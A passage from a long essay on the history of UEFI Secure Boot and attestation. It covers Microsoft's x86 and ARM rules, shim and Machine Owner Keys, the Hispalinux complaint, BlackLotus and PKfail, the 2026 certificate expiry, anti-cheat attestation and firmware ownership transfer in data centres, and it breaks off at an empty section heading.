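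The plan would have given owners more control than Garrett's. An owner with the platform key could sign a modified operating system and remove the original vendor's key, so that the PC would start only the modified version. The plan's weakness was that a PC in setup mode has no protection, so whatever software starts first can take control. For nearly all buyers that would be the factory-installed copy of Windows, so the risk was probably small. Its proposers believed the plan was compatible with the draft Windows 8 rules, but the rules Microsoft published excluded it by requiring PCs to leave the factory with a platform key installed and Secure Boot on.

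Bottomley and Corbet also wanted an independent certificate authority, an organization that would issue keys to both hardware makers and operating-system companies. Garrett estimated in 2012 that setting one up would cost "at least millions" and take more than a year. No one did.

### The rules of December 2011

Microsoft's certification requirements, dated December 2011, settled the matter for most PCs. In January 2012 the journalist Glyn Moody noticed that page 116 had one set of rules for machines with ARM processors, the kind found in phones and tablets, and another for all other machines, which in practice meant those with Intel and AMD's x86 processors.

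Microsoft now required x86 machines to offer the controls that Mangefeste had left to the makers' discretion. The firmware had to have a Custom Mode in which a physically present user could change the allowed and forbidden lists and the platform key, or at least clear all four Secure Boot stores, which put the machine in setup mode. That user also had to be able to disable Secure Boot without the maker's secret key. Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems*, the later edition for Windows 8.1, kept both rules. Software running on the PC could not turn the check off, and the firmware could not offer to start a program that had failed it. Windows servers could ship with Secure Boot disabled, and their administrators could turn it off remotely through a strongly authenticated management connection.

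The rule for ARM was the reverse: "it is forbidden to enable Custom Mode". Makers also had to ensure that nobody could disable Secure Boot. For ARM devices with Connected Standby, a low-power sleep mode, the Windows 8.1 edition allowed only one entry in db, Microsoft's certificate for Windows. Another company's boot loader might not start even with a Microsoft signature, because Microsoft signed other companies' software with a different key.

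Williamson (2012), in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*, objected on behalf of the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects. He argued that the ARM restrictions had nothing to do with security, since Microsoft required Custom Mode on x86 and would hardly have done so if it were a threat. He suggested three other reasons for the different rules. Intel, a founder of the UEFI Forum, dominated the PC market, and the forum's recommendations were close to the x86 rules. Many Microsoft customers would want to run Windows 7 or XP on a new PC, while no older Windows existed for ARM. Microsoft also had about 90 percent of the market for PC operating systems, enough to interest competition regulators, but only a tiny share of phones and tablets.

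Williamson was somewhat too categorical about security, because without an off switch a swindler can't talk the owner into disabling Secure Boot and a thief can't disable it either. But Microsoft had accepted those risks on hundreds of millions of PCs, so they can't explain why it treated ARM differently. Doran's remarks support the explanation about older Windows versions. The explanation about regulators is plausible but remains a guess, because Microsoft gave no reasons. When Mackie asked about the rules, a spokesperson only pointed back to Mangefeste's post (Mackie, 2012, *Windows 8 'Secure Boot' Issue Could Apply Only to ARM Hardware*). Mackie noted that Microsoft might claim "PCs" in the post had meant x86 machines, though makers were already planning ARM laptops.

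Williamson feared that these would be the first PCs that could never run anything but Windows. Microsoft's own ARM tablet, the Surface RT, did have that restriction when it went on sale in October 2012. Few people bought it, and in July 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge for unsold stock and price cuts. The lock affected far fewer owners than he had expected because of weak sales rather than Microsoft's policy.

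### Shim

Garrett did not think Custom Mode solved the problem for ordinary users. In a blog post quoted in Linux Magazine's *UEFI Developments*, he wrote that people had worked hard to make installing Linux as easy as putting a CD in a drive, and that sending users into the firmware's menus would limit Linux to those with technical skill.

By then Microsoft had begun to sign boot programs for other companies. A developer opened an account with the certificate company Verisign, paid a fee, uploaded the program and got back a signed copy about a day later. Garrett called this "distasteful" but saw no other sensible way to start Linux on every new PC. The trouble was that distributions change their boot loaders and kernels often, and nobody wanted to wait for Microsoft each time. The solution was a small program called shim, which seldom needs to change. The start-up sequence has four steps:

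1. The firmware loads shim, finds Microsoft's signature on it, checks that signature against db and dbx, and starts it.
2. Shim loads the full boot loader, usually GRUB 2, and checks it against the distribution's public key, which the distribution built into shim before sending it to Microsoft.
3. The boot loader loads the Linux kernel, and shim's code checks the kernel in the same way.
4. The kernel checks the signatures on its modules, the drivers and other components that it loads while running.

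Microsoft's signature thus covers only shim. The distribution signs everything loaded after it and can release a new kernel without Microsoft's approval. Ubuntu shipped a version with shim in October 2012, and Fedora, which Red Hat sponsors, followed in January 2013.

Shim also changed the legal question about GRUB 2, which is licensed under GPLv3. Garrett and others discussed it with the FSF and agreed that distributions need not disclose their signing keys as long as users can install their own. Whatever Microsoft's motive, its x86 rules guaranteed that users could, which helped makers sell PCs with GRUB 2 preinstalled without violating the license.

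### Machine Owner Keys

With shim alone, a user who changed one line of the kernel would still have to ask the distribution to sign the result or go into the firmware's menus. Developers at SUSE, another Linux company, proposed that shim keep its own list of keys, later called the Machine Owner Keys, or MOK. The list is stored in a type of firmware variable that software can access only during start-up, so neither the administrator nor a virus with the administrator's powers can change it once the operating system is running.

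To enroll a key, an owner generates a key pair and signs her kernel with the private key. From Linux, she runs the tool mokutil, which records a request to add the public key and prompts her to choose a one-time password. When the PC restarts, shim finds the request and opens a small program, MokManager, before Linux loads. MokManager shows the request and prompts her for the password. If she types it correctly and confirms, MokManager adds the key to the protected list, and shim accepts her kernel from then on.

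The password links the request to the person at the keyboard. Malware with full control of Linux could request approval for its own key, but the owner would see an unexpected screen at the next restart and would not know the password. A scammer could still get her to approve the key by telling her what to type, an objection critics had also raised to Owner Override.

This procedure gives owners most of what Garrett had asked the firmware makers for, and it works the same way on every brand of PC because it is part of shim. At the end of November 2012, Garrett released a signed copy of shim that any distribution could use. A small distribution put its public key on the installation disc, and the user enrolled it at first start. The procedure is nearly his sixth option, except that it runs in software Microsoft has signed.

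Shim did little for owners of many machines, because both MokManager and Custom Mode require someone to be physically present at each one. Garrett admitted that this was "not a solved problem" for anyone with thousands of computers. He expected large buyers to persuade manufacturers to ship machines in setup mode or with the buyer's keys already installed, which a household could not persuade them to do.

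### Microsoft as default gatekeeper

From February 2013, Microsoft staff reviewed signing requests by hand twice a week, and approval took about five business days, according to the company's *Windows Certification Newsletter* (2013). A submitted program could not let untrusted code run or be under GPLv3 or a similar license. Shim has a more permissive license and loads the GPLv3-licensed GRUB 2 separately, so Microsoft never had to sign GPLv3 code.

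The condition about untrusted code affected Linux itself. The kernel's kexec function starts a new kernel from the running one without going back through the firmware. An attacker could install a properly signed Linux on a Windows PC and then use kexec to start an altered copy of Windows. Garrett expected Microsoft to respond by adding the Linux boot loader to dbx, after which a Red Hat customer's server might fail to restart. So distributions planned to disable kexec when Secure Boot was on, along with some ways for programs to make hardware write directly to memory.

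Garrett also expected to disable hibernation, which saves memory to disk and restores it later, because an attacker could forge the saved copy. In a comment on Edge's report, a regular user of hibernation complained that Red Hat would be removing it "to appease Microsoft". The limits were also defensible because an attacker who gained administrator rights on a Linux machine could use the same functions. But they restricted the machine's administrator, who is often its owner, and they came when they did because of the threat of a ban. The owner could restore the functions by turning Secure Boot off.

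Microsoft's control was weaker in Custom Mode, where the owner of an x86 PC could delete Microsoft's keys and install her own platform key. Microsoft could then no longer approve or ban anything on that machine. But if her graphics card's start-up code was signed by Microsoft, she had to approve that code herself or start the PC with a blank screen. Resetting the firmware to factory settings also restored the original keys.

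Most people never open the firmware's menus, so their PCs would start only Windows and whatever else Microsoft had signed. Linux companies relied on that, but the certification rules required only the certificate for Windows. Microsoft signed shim under a separate certificate, which makers could leave out and still qualify for the logo. Both 2011 certificates were due to expire in 2026.

### The Hispalinux complaint

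In March 2013 Hispalinux, a Spanish association of Linux users and developers with 8,000 members, filed a complaint with the European Commission. Its head, the lawyer José María Lancho, delivered the 14-page document to the Commission's office in Madrid, the Basque broadcaster EITB reported. The complaint described Secure Boot as an "obstruction mechanism" that forced users to get keys from Microsoft before they could install another operating system. Silicon UK's *Linux Users In Spain File An Official Complaint Against Microsoft* reported that Microsoft defended UEFI as a widely used standard and offered to answer questions.

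The timing looked favorable because the Commission had fined Microsoft $728 million earlier that month for failing to offer Windows 7 users a choice of browser, and Redmond Channel Partner (2013) suggested that such fines might have given the company a bad reputation there. But in January the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, had already replied to members of the European Parliament about Secure Boot. Almunia (2013), in *Parliamentary question*, wrote that the Commission had no evidence of a breach of competition law and would keep monitoring the market. He relied on the understanding that PC makers "can decide" to let users turn Secure Boot off. In fact, Microsoft required them to allow this on x86 machines and prohibited it on ARM machines.

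The complaint was wrong about x86 PCs, because by March 2013 an owner could turn the check off, enroll a key or install a distribution that already had a signed shim. It was right about ARM devices, but Microsoft had little power in that market, and market power is normally the first thing a competition authority looks for. The association's better point was that Microsoft had written the x86 guarantee into its own logo program and could later remove it.

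ID.nl's *Fresh antitrust complaint about Windows Secure Boot* reports that Hispalinux added material to its complaint in April 2013. Microsoft filed a formal response early in 2014. Hispalinux called it "full of inaccuracies and falsehoods" and sent a rebuttal. Its spokesman, Paul Brown, said that after more than a year the group had "hit a stone wall". For Windows 10, Microsoft then stopped requiring PC makers to include an off switch for Secure Boot, and Hispalinux announced that it would revive the case with this as new evidence. The Commission said only that its assessment was continuing, and it does not appear to have announced a decision since.

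## Secure Boot and attestation in everyday use, 2014 to 2026

In March 2015, Microsoft stopped requiring makers of Windows 10 desktops and laptops to let owners turn Secure Boot off, and left the choice to each maker. Makers of Windows phones had to leave the option out.

Nearly all PC makers kept the option to turn Secure Boot off, probably for the reason Mark Doran had given in 2011, that too many customers still needed older software. Williamson's fears about ARM machines did not come true either. Unlike the Surface RT, the Windows laptops with ARM processors that went on sale from 2018 generally let their owners turn Secure Boot off. Microsoft's rules no longer guarantee this choice, so owners depend on manufacturers to keep offering it.

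Since 2022, Microsoft has required "Secured-core" PCs, a class of business machine with extra protections, to ship with firmware that does not trust the certificate used to sign shim, the small program that starts most versions of Linux. In July 2022, Matthew Garrett found that a new Lenovo ThinkPad would not start Linux from a USB stick until he changed a firmware setting. He argued that the restriction added no security, because a TPM already withholds the disk key when another operating system starts. An expert can change the setting in a few minutes, but a newcomer may conclude that Linux doesn't work on the machine.

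### Old software with valid signatures

The lock on Microsoft's ARM tablets lasted until August 2016, when two researchers using the names MY123 and Slipstream published a way around it. They had found a kind of Secure Boot policy, a small file signed by Microsoft that controls how strictly the Windows boot manager checks what it loads. No secret key had leaked, although the press wrote of a leaked "golden key". Microsoft had made the file while developing a new release of Windows 10, and it turned on a test mode in which the boot manager runs programs signed by anyone. Newer boot managers applied the file only as a supplement to a tablet's main policy. Older ones applied it on its own, so an owner with administrator rights could install it alongside an older boot manager and start any operating system.

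Microsoft called this a jailbreak, said it did not affect desktop PCs, and issued patches in July and August. The researchers replied that Microsoft could never ban every old boot manager, because installation discs, recovery partitions and backups all contain them. The flaw let Surface RT owners turn off Secure Boot, which Microsoft had not allowed.

The same difficulty has since helped criminals. BlackLotus, malware that runs before the operating system, was on sale for about $5,000 in 2022. According to the firmware-security company Eclypsium, it replaces the current Windows boot manager with an older one that Microsoft had signed and that has a known flaw, then loads unsigned drivers and disables BitLocker. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2023, but the patch only changes the copy on the disk. The firmware accepts the old boot manager until someone adds it to dbx, the list of banned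 boot software. Microsoft left it to administrators to trigger the ban because it would also disable their older recovery media.

In August 2024 a Windows update automatically banned some Linux boot loaders by setting a minimum version for them, to block a flawed release of GRUB 2. Microsoft had meant to spare PCs that also had Linux installed, but it failed to detect many of them, and Linux would no longer start. Garrett had expected in 2012 that Microsoft would one day ban a Linux boot loader. Microsoft did have that power, but in this case used it by mistake, not to fend off an attack on Windows. Owners could recover by turning Secure Boot off and resetting the record of minimum versions. Microsoft did not release a complete fix until May 2025.

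It is hard to say how much protection owners got in return. Microsoft cites a 62 percent drop in security incidents with Windows 11, including a threefold reduction in firmware attacks. That figure covers credential safeguards, malware shields and application protection together, so it doesn't show what Secure Boot contributed. BlackLotus is better, though indirect, evidence that Secure Boot made boot loader attacks harder but still possible. Around 2012 malware could overwrite the boot loader, but ten years later the sellers of BlackLotus needed a flawed program with a valid Microsoft signature.

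### Test keys in shipped machines

In July 2024 the security company Binarly announced that many PC makers had never created their own platform key, the key at the top of the Secure Boot hierarchy. AMI, which sells the firmware that PC makers adapt to their machines, had given customers sample keys for testing, and most of the certificates carried the words "DO NOT TRUST". *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a news report that names Fujitsu, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro among the companies whose products contained these test keys. Someone had also published the private half of one of the keys on the code-sharing site GitHub.

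Binarly called the problem PKfail. An attacker who has the leaked secret key and administrator rights on an affected PC can sign a new entry for the key exchange store and use that entry to add their own key to the allowed list. They can then install a boot loader that the firmware treats as genuine, even with Secure Boot on.

Eclypsium counts more than 813 affected models, and heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot* counts more than 900. According to Candid.Technology, Binarly found 22 different untrusted keys in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024, and these keys affected more than 10 percent of the firmware images in Binarly's collection.

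Binarly also let the public upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that 791 of 10,095 uploaded images contained an untrusted platform key. His rate of 8.5 percent is the ratio of bad images to good ones; the share of all images is 7.8 percent. People chose what to upload, so the sample is not random, but the rate is close to Binarly's own figure. The leaked key was the most common, appearing in 230 images. The affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines. A test key that another firmware company, Insyde, had generated in 2011 turned up in products still on the market in 2024.

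A standard argument for vendor control is that manufacturers will look after keys better than their customers would. PKfail is a serious counterexample, because the same careless choice left hundreds of models vulnerable. An owner who had replaced the maker's platform key with her own was safe from this attack. Buyers would also have been mostly safe under Bottomley and Corbet's 2011 plan, in which each PC running a free operating system would have generated its own platform key.

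### Institutions with their own keys

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had explained how to make that replacement in its September 2020 guide, *UEFI Secure Boot Customization*. For administrators who turned Secure Boot off because it interfered with their software, the guide recommended changing the keys instead.

The guide describes partial customization, in which the institution keeps the factory keys and adds its own, so its machines start Windows, ordinary Linux and anything the institution has signed. It also describes full customization, in which the institution replaces all the factory keys. An administrator generates key pairs for the platform key, the key exchange store and the allowed list, signs the approved boot loaders and kernels, and loads the public keys into each machine's firmware. After that, neither Microsoft nor the PC maker can approve or ban boot software on those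 machines.

Full customization takes continuing work. The institution has to sign each new boot loader, approve the start-up code on its graphics and network cards, and guard a secret key that could compromise all its computers if stolen. It must also copy Microsoft's bans on flawed software by hand, or its machines will keep starting that software. A government agency with a security staff can do this, but few others seem to. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) discusses Linux users' dependence on Microsoft's keys. One reader was surprised that personal keys were not more common, and others replied that they are rare because shim works without anyone putting the firmware into setup mode.

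### The certificates that expired in 2026

Nearly all PCs depended on fifteen-year certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. A certificate is a signed statement of who holds a public key and for how long. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists the dates and the replacement certificates.

| Expiry in 2026 | 2011 certificate | What Microsoft signed with it | Replacement |
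|---|---|---|---|
| June 24 | Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the allowed and banned lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| June 27 | Microsoft UEFI CA | Other companies' boot loaders, including shim, and start-up code for add-on cards | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders, Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
| October 19 | Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

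Many people expected their computers to stop starting when Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired, but the machines kept working. The Debian Linux project's wiki (2026) explains that the UEFI specification expects firmware to ignore the dates and check only the signatures. Firmware has no reliable clock, and an attacker who controls the machine can set the clock back, so enforcing the dates would add little protection. A reader of Edge's article pointed out that if firmware did enforce them, many graphics and network cards would have failed on the same day. Lukoshko's *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired*, written after the June dates, confirmed that the expiry invalidated nothing already signed.

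A PC without the 2023 certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). It can no longer receive new versions of the Windows boot manager, new bans, or fixes for flaws in the early stages of start-up, and it will not start Linux boot loaders that carry only the new signature. Eclypsium overstated the problem when it warned that such a machine would stay exposed "forever", or until its maker issued new firmware. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) states that a PC can still take the new certificates after the old ones expire, provided it can start Windows and install updates. The firmware doesn't check dates, so it still accepts an update that Microsoft signed with the old key.

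### Who had to act

For most home PCs, Microsoft delivered the new Secure Boot certificates through Windows Update. It used diagnostic data from PCs to decide which models could safely receive them, and it excluded unsupported versions of Windows and machines with Secure Boot turned off. Company IT departments had to update their own computers. Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* reported that many PCs made since 2024, and almost all those shipped in 2025, already had the new certificates. Microsoft called its own updates "an assist, not a guarantee" and wrote that the customer is "ultimately responsible", although the customer had not chosen the certificates or their lifetime and on most PCs could not issue a replacement.

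PC makers had to help too, since only the holder of the platform key can approve a new entry in the key exchange store. Edge reports that at least one manufacturer had lost the secret half of its platform key. Richard Hughes, who maintains the main service for updating firmware from Linux, told Linux developers in July 2025 that updates to the key exchange store succeeded about 98 percent of the time and updates to the allowed list about 99 percent. Even a 2 percent failure rate would leave 20,000 of every million PCs without the update.

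Some failures were worse than a missed update. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* says the update tools block the change on some HP and Fujitsu machines until their firmware is updated, because earlier attempts had left computers unable to start. In July 2026 Microsoft held back the update on certain older PCs (Collins, 2026, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*). Dell gave its 14th- to 16th-generation PowerEdge servers new firmware but not the 12th and 13th generations. If a machine's firmware still has the old defaults, resetting its settings erases the new certificates, and an updated Windows will not start until someone restores them from a USB stick. Changing the allowed list also changes the TPM's measurements, so unlocking disks sealed to those measurements may require a recovery key.

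Linux distributions had the least time. Organizations that issue certificates usually begin replacing them halfway through their life, which would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and started signing shim with them in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired. *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (2026) reports that Steve McIntyre, who helps review shim before Microsoft signs it, was surprised five weeks before the deadline by how few distributions had submitted a new version. Microsoft returned two copies of shim, one signed with each key, and his remedy was to attach both signatures to a single file that nearly every PC would accept. Debian, Red Hat and AlmaLinux did this. Meanwhile, some new PCs trusted only the 2023 certificates and would not start older Linux discs.

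According to the Debian wiki page on the rollover, the certificate expiry does not affect machines whose Secure Boot relies solely on their owners' keys. This is a clear practical benefit of owner keys, since these owners had no deadline to meet and did not have to wait for Microsoft, a PC maker or a distribution. In return, they had to do all the signing and revocation themselves. The wiki advises everyone else to leave Secure Boot on and install the new certificates.

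The new certificates also let Microsoft sign the code on graphics cards separately from other companies' boot loaders, which it had signed under the same certificate. An owner can now trust a graphics card's code without trusting all of those boot loaders. A PC maker can do the same and ship a machine that accepts any graphics card but won't boot Linux.

In 2027, Microsoft will also replace the certificates behind Windows Update. PCs that miss this change could lose security fixes of every kind, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026). Owners' Secure Boot keys will not help, because Windows accepts updates only from Microsoft.

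### Attestation on phones

PC owners thus kept most of their choice over what runs. Attestation, Schoen's main concern, has restricted owners more, first on phones. Google's Play Integrity, which replaced an earlier service called SafetyNet, lets an app's developer check whether a phone is in an approved state. The phone's secure hardware signs a statement that records whether the start-up software is locked and which key verified the operating system. Google evaluates the evidence and returns a verdict at up to three levels: basic, device and strong. The device level means, roughly, that the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified.

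GrapheneOS is a security-focused version of Android. On Google's Pixel phones, an owner can unlock the start-up software, enroll the GrapheneOS key and lock the phone again. The phone then has full verified boot and refuses any system not signed with that key. Garrett wanted much the same for PCs in 2011. The hardware's signed statement includes the fingerprint of the enrolled key, so a bank could accept GrapheneOS by adding a few fingerprints to a list. The project publishes the fingerprints and asks developers to add them.

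Most companies use Google's verdict instead, and GrapheneOS reaches only the basic level because Google has not certified it. Its users cannot make contactless payments with Google Wallet, and some banking apps refuse to run. The project objects that a certified phone with no security updates for several years can pass the device level while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails. The objection is reasonable, because certification shows that a manufacturer has met Google's terms and is only loosely related to how safe the phone is today. In 2025 Google began to require a security update from the past year for the strong level on recent versions of Android. This keeps neglected phones from passing where an app demands that level, but GrapheneOS still reaches only the basic level.

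Google reported in early 2025 that apps using these features saw, on average, 80 percent less usage from unverified and untrusted sources. Much of that usage was surely fraud. But Google's figure doesn't separate thieves with tampered phones from owners who changed their systems on purpose, a defect Schoen found in any list of approved software.

Rare systems are at the disadvantage Schoen predicted, but he expected each service to bear the cost of studying which software to accept. Instead, Google does this once for everyone, so demanding attestation costs an app developer almost nothing, and even small developers with little to protect can demand it. GrapheneOS has a few hundred thousand users, while Android runs on more than three billion devices, so a bank that excludes GrapheneOS loses perhaps one customer in ten thousand.

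### The web proposal that Google withdrew

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would bring the same arrangement to websites. A site could ask a visitor's browser for a signed token, and the browser would get one from an attester, such as the maker of the operating system, that vouched for the device and the software running on it. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in browser games.

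The Web Environment Integrity explainer considered a "holdback" to discourage sites from turning away visitors without a token. Browsers would withhold the token from a small share of visitors at random, so a site that refused everyone without one would lose some ordinary customers. The idea is close to Schoen's argument of 2003, since it protects people by keeping the outsider uncertain. But a holdback works only while the share is large enough to deter sites from refusing those visitors, and sites that want reliable tokens would press for a smaller share.

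Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, formally opposed the proposal, and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers rejected it. EFF objected on the same ground as in 2003, that a computer should report what its owner wants it to. In November 2023 Google dropped the plan and turned to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps. So Schoen's example of MSN refusing rival browsers has not recurred with hardware enforcement. A bank's website still cannot verify the visitor's operating system, though its app can.

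Some attestation has reached the web. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to obtain tokens that let users skip the puzzles some sites use to block bots. The design splits the work so that Apple does not learn which site the person is visiting and the site does not learn which device it is. A visitor without a token can still solve the puzzle, so this is much milder than refusing access, at least while the puzzles remain solvable.

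### Games that demand Secure Boot

EFF conceded in 2003 that attestation had uses in network games. Cheating software has since become a business, and the most effective cheats load before Windows or beneath it, where the game's own checks cannot detect them. Valorant, a shooting game, began requiring Secure Boot and a TPM on Windows 11 in 2021. Battlefield 6 required Secure Boot when it came out in 2025, and strict enforcement of its TPM 2.0 requirement began on August 28, 2026 (Kicevski, *Battlefield 6 Will Tighten Anti-Cheat Rules for Season 4*, 2026). The test version of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4 also required both. *Wymagania sprzętowe bety Call of Duty* (PC Format, 2026) noted that a GTX 970, a graphics card from 2014, was in theory fast enough to play it, so the lack of these security features was all that kept some people with adequate PCs from playing.

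Electronic Arts, the publisher of Battlefield 6, said its anti-cheat system blocked about 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper in the first days of the game's public test in August 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how many attempts succeeded or how many would have been stopped by Secure Boot alone. Christian Buhl, the game's technical director, said he wished the studio did not have to require Secure Boot, because the requirement kept some people from playing.

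Windows players usually have to change only a firmware setting, but Linux players face a harder condition. In October 2026 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and an anti-cheat system that many other studios use, published requirements for a new Linux version. Epic's *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) requires a TPM, measured boot, Secure Boot, and a kernel signed with a "well-known" key. Epic keeps the list of these keys, though it hopes to make the list open source and invites distributions to apply. Drivers from outside the kernel must also come from an organization with a key on the list.

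An owner who compiles her own kernel, signs it and enrolls her key through shim has done everything Garrett and the Free Software Foundation asked for in 2012, but Epic still does not let her play. Schoen's Netrek players were in almost the same position. Epic has a real reason to refuse, because a modified kernel can feed false data to the anti-cheat program.

Unlimited Freedom's reply to EFF about baselines applies to Fortnite, which has never been available on Linux because, Epic says, protection is weaker there. The new system therefore takes nothing away from Fortnite players, and it opens the game to people who run a standard distribution. But Epic will also let studios whose games already run on Linux switch from the old anti-cheat system to the new one. Where they do, people who now play on a kernel they built themselves will lose access to those games, which is the loss EFF warned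 of.

Microsoft is preparing a general version of such checks. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (November 2026) describes a single true-or-false result that Windows computes at start-up from the security chip's measurements. The result is true only if the PC meets eight conditions, including Secure Boot, a security processor and a ban on unsigned drivers. Apps can request the result or a signed token that proves it. Microsoft is testing the feature and plans a general release in 2027.

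A yes-or-no answer reveals less about the owner than a log of everything the PC started, which improves on the designs of 2003. It also means that checking a PC takes Windows developers almost no effort, as Play Integrity did for checking phones. Game makers could therefore use the result to block PCs, as Killian's *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC* (2026) points out. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) lists Battle.net, a game launcher that Microsoft owns, among the apps that will see the result. Owners can switch off any of the protections and restart. Anderson's remark that a user might have "more freedom" and "less choice" describes their position well.

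### Where Anderson's forecasts failed

Anderson's prediction about office software, which was central to his economic argument, was much less accurate. The law firm in his example could switch from Microsoft Office today without asking a thousand clients for certificates. Companies do use rights management to limit who may open a document, but access depends mainly on the reader's account, not on a TPM's report. Microsoft's hold on its business customers now comes more from subscriptions and online storage, which need no special hardware. Film companies did get hardware copy protection, but in graphics processors and phone chips, so a Linux PC often receives a lower-resolution stream.

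Remote censorship through trusted hardware has not happened on PCs either. The closest case involved a locked appliance, the Kindle. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded the buyers and apologized. It deleted the books through its control of the device's software and customers' accounts, without needing attestation. No government is known to have used the chips to shut down another country's PCs, a scenario Anderson imagined at the Berlin symposium.

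He was closer to right that a court could bypass a computer's owner by going to the software company. When someone sets up a Windows PC with a Microsoft account, Windows usually stores a copy of the BitLocker recovery key with Microsoft. In 2025 Microsoft gave the FBI, which had a warrant, the keys to three laptops in a fraud investigation on Guam. The TPM had protected the disks as designed, and the owners could have stored the keys somewhere other than with Microsoft.

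## Owner keys in data-center hardware, 2018 to 2026

Matthew Garrett expected in 2012 that companies buying PCs by the thousand would persuade manufacturers to install the buyers' keys at the factory. The largest buyers, the cloud companies, have since also asked for a say over firmware, which on an ordinary PC only the maker can replace. They put chips from dozens of suppliers into machines that they rent to strangers, and altered firmware in one chip could expose a customer's data. They also want to sell the chips when they have finished with them. These reasons have little to do with Stallman's. Much of the bargaining has taken place in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that Facebook started in 2011 to share data-center hardware designs.

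### IBM's account of firmware ownership

Members of the Open Compute Project kept running into the question of who owned a device's firmware, and three IBM researchers wrote them a tutorial, *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018). It quotes Ron Minnich, a Google engineer: "If you don't own your firmware, your firmware owns you". The tutorial defines the firmware owner as the party that controls which firmware may run on a device. That party need not have bought the device or have it on site, so a company can legally own a server while the manufacturer remains the firmware owner.

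In the simplest case, a data center buys a thousand identical devices, updates them for some years and sends them to a company that strips them for parts. Real cases also involve component suppliers, assemblers who build devices for another brand, outside firmware writers, testers, security reviewers and the data center's own customers. The keys change as the device passes between them. On an open factory floor, anyone may replace the keys, because the device is only running tests. At final testing, operators install production keys to confirm that signature checking works. The customer may later replace those with keys it guards more strictly.

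Whoever installs the first key becomes the firmware owner, even if that is an attacker. In imprinting, a device accepts keys from whoever sets it up. This is convenient, but a thief who intercepts a shipment can imprint the devices and send them on. The hardware is then genuine and may report legitimate firmware while running the thief's. Alternatively, the manufacturer and the next company in the supply chain can share a temporary key, but only if the manufacturer knows who comes next. When security matters most, Palmer and colleagues prefer permanent keys installed at a secure factory. They also describe a mixed approach, in which the vendor's permanent keys control one part of the firmware and the customer imprints keys for the rest.

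For later transfers, they propose that the device store the public keys of the current firmware owner, the previous owner and a designated successor, plus a yes-or-no entry for whether the previous owner may take the device back. The record fits in less than six kilobytes.

Suppose a bank sells a storage server to a hospital. The bank signs an order naming the hospital's key as successor, and the device then rejects anybody else. If the bank has made the transfer reversible, both effectively control the device until the hospital accepts. After that, the hospital can erase the bank's key. A seller who doesn't yet know the buyer can transfer ownership to a shared service key, but then anyone with that key, including the seller, can claim the device.

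### Device Ownership Transfer, step by step

IBM's scheme requires the seller to sign something for each sale, which takes a lot of coordination at the scale of a cloud company. Many chips did not allow transfer at all. The CHIPS Alliance, a group that develops open-source chip designs, explains in *Device Ownership Transfer* that manufacturers traditionally burned the accepted keys into fuses, tiny parts of a chip that change permanently when programmed. Putting a buyer's key in the fuses protects the buyer well but ties the chip to that buyer for good. The alliance presents this as a problem of resale value and electronic waste. It asked how control of a computer could change hands, which manufacturers could agree on more easily than Stallman and Schoen's question of who should have that control.

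The Open Compute Project's specification for this, also called Device Ownership Transfer, came from two Nvidia engineers, Hillier and Zhang. The chip begins in a default state and returns to it between owners:

1. The chip arrives with no owner keys and starts firmware that the vendor has signed.
2. The owner sends the chip the public half of a code-signing key. The chip now also requires the owner's signature on its firmware. It keeps this key in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
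3. The owner sends the public half of another key, the locking key, along with a signature made with the secret half. The chip stores both public keys permanently. From now on, anyone who wants to change the code-signing key needs the locking key's signature.
4. To sell the chip, the owner asks it for a challenge, such as a random number, signs that number on a separate computer with the locking key, and returns the signature. The chip checks it and erases the locking key. The next power-off erases the code-signing key too, and the chip is back at step 1.

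The vendor takes no part in the release, and the seller doesn't need to know who the buyer will be. The signing computer can stay off the network, so an intruder in the data center cannot release the chips.

Owners can stop at step 2 if they have equipment that resends the key after every power-off and checks that it arrived. Owners who do not want to sign firmware can install a locking key without a code-signing key. The chip then runs firmware with only the vendor's signature, but no one else can claim the chip.

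An owner may also choose an easier challenge than a random number, either the chip's own identifier or a fixed value. With a fixed value, one signature unlocks every chip locked with the same key. That would save time when emptying a warehouse, but a thief who copied the signature could also unlock those chips.

Hillier and Zhang accept the weakness that, with imprinting, whoever installs the first keys becomes the owner. They rely on attestation to catch a theft, and ask vendors to include the installed owner keys in each chip's signed report. They also let the owner set the minimum acceptable firmware version, which resets to the vendor's baseline when ownership is transferred.

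The design could also divide control between a cloud company and a customer renting one of its servers. The customer would hold the code-signing key and approve the firmware, while the company would hold the locking key so that it could still recover its machine. Hillier and Zhang describe this as a possible extension that is at an early stage of discussion.

### Caliptra and the owner veto

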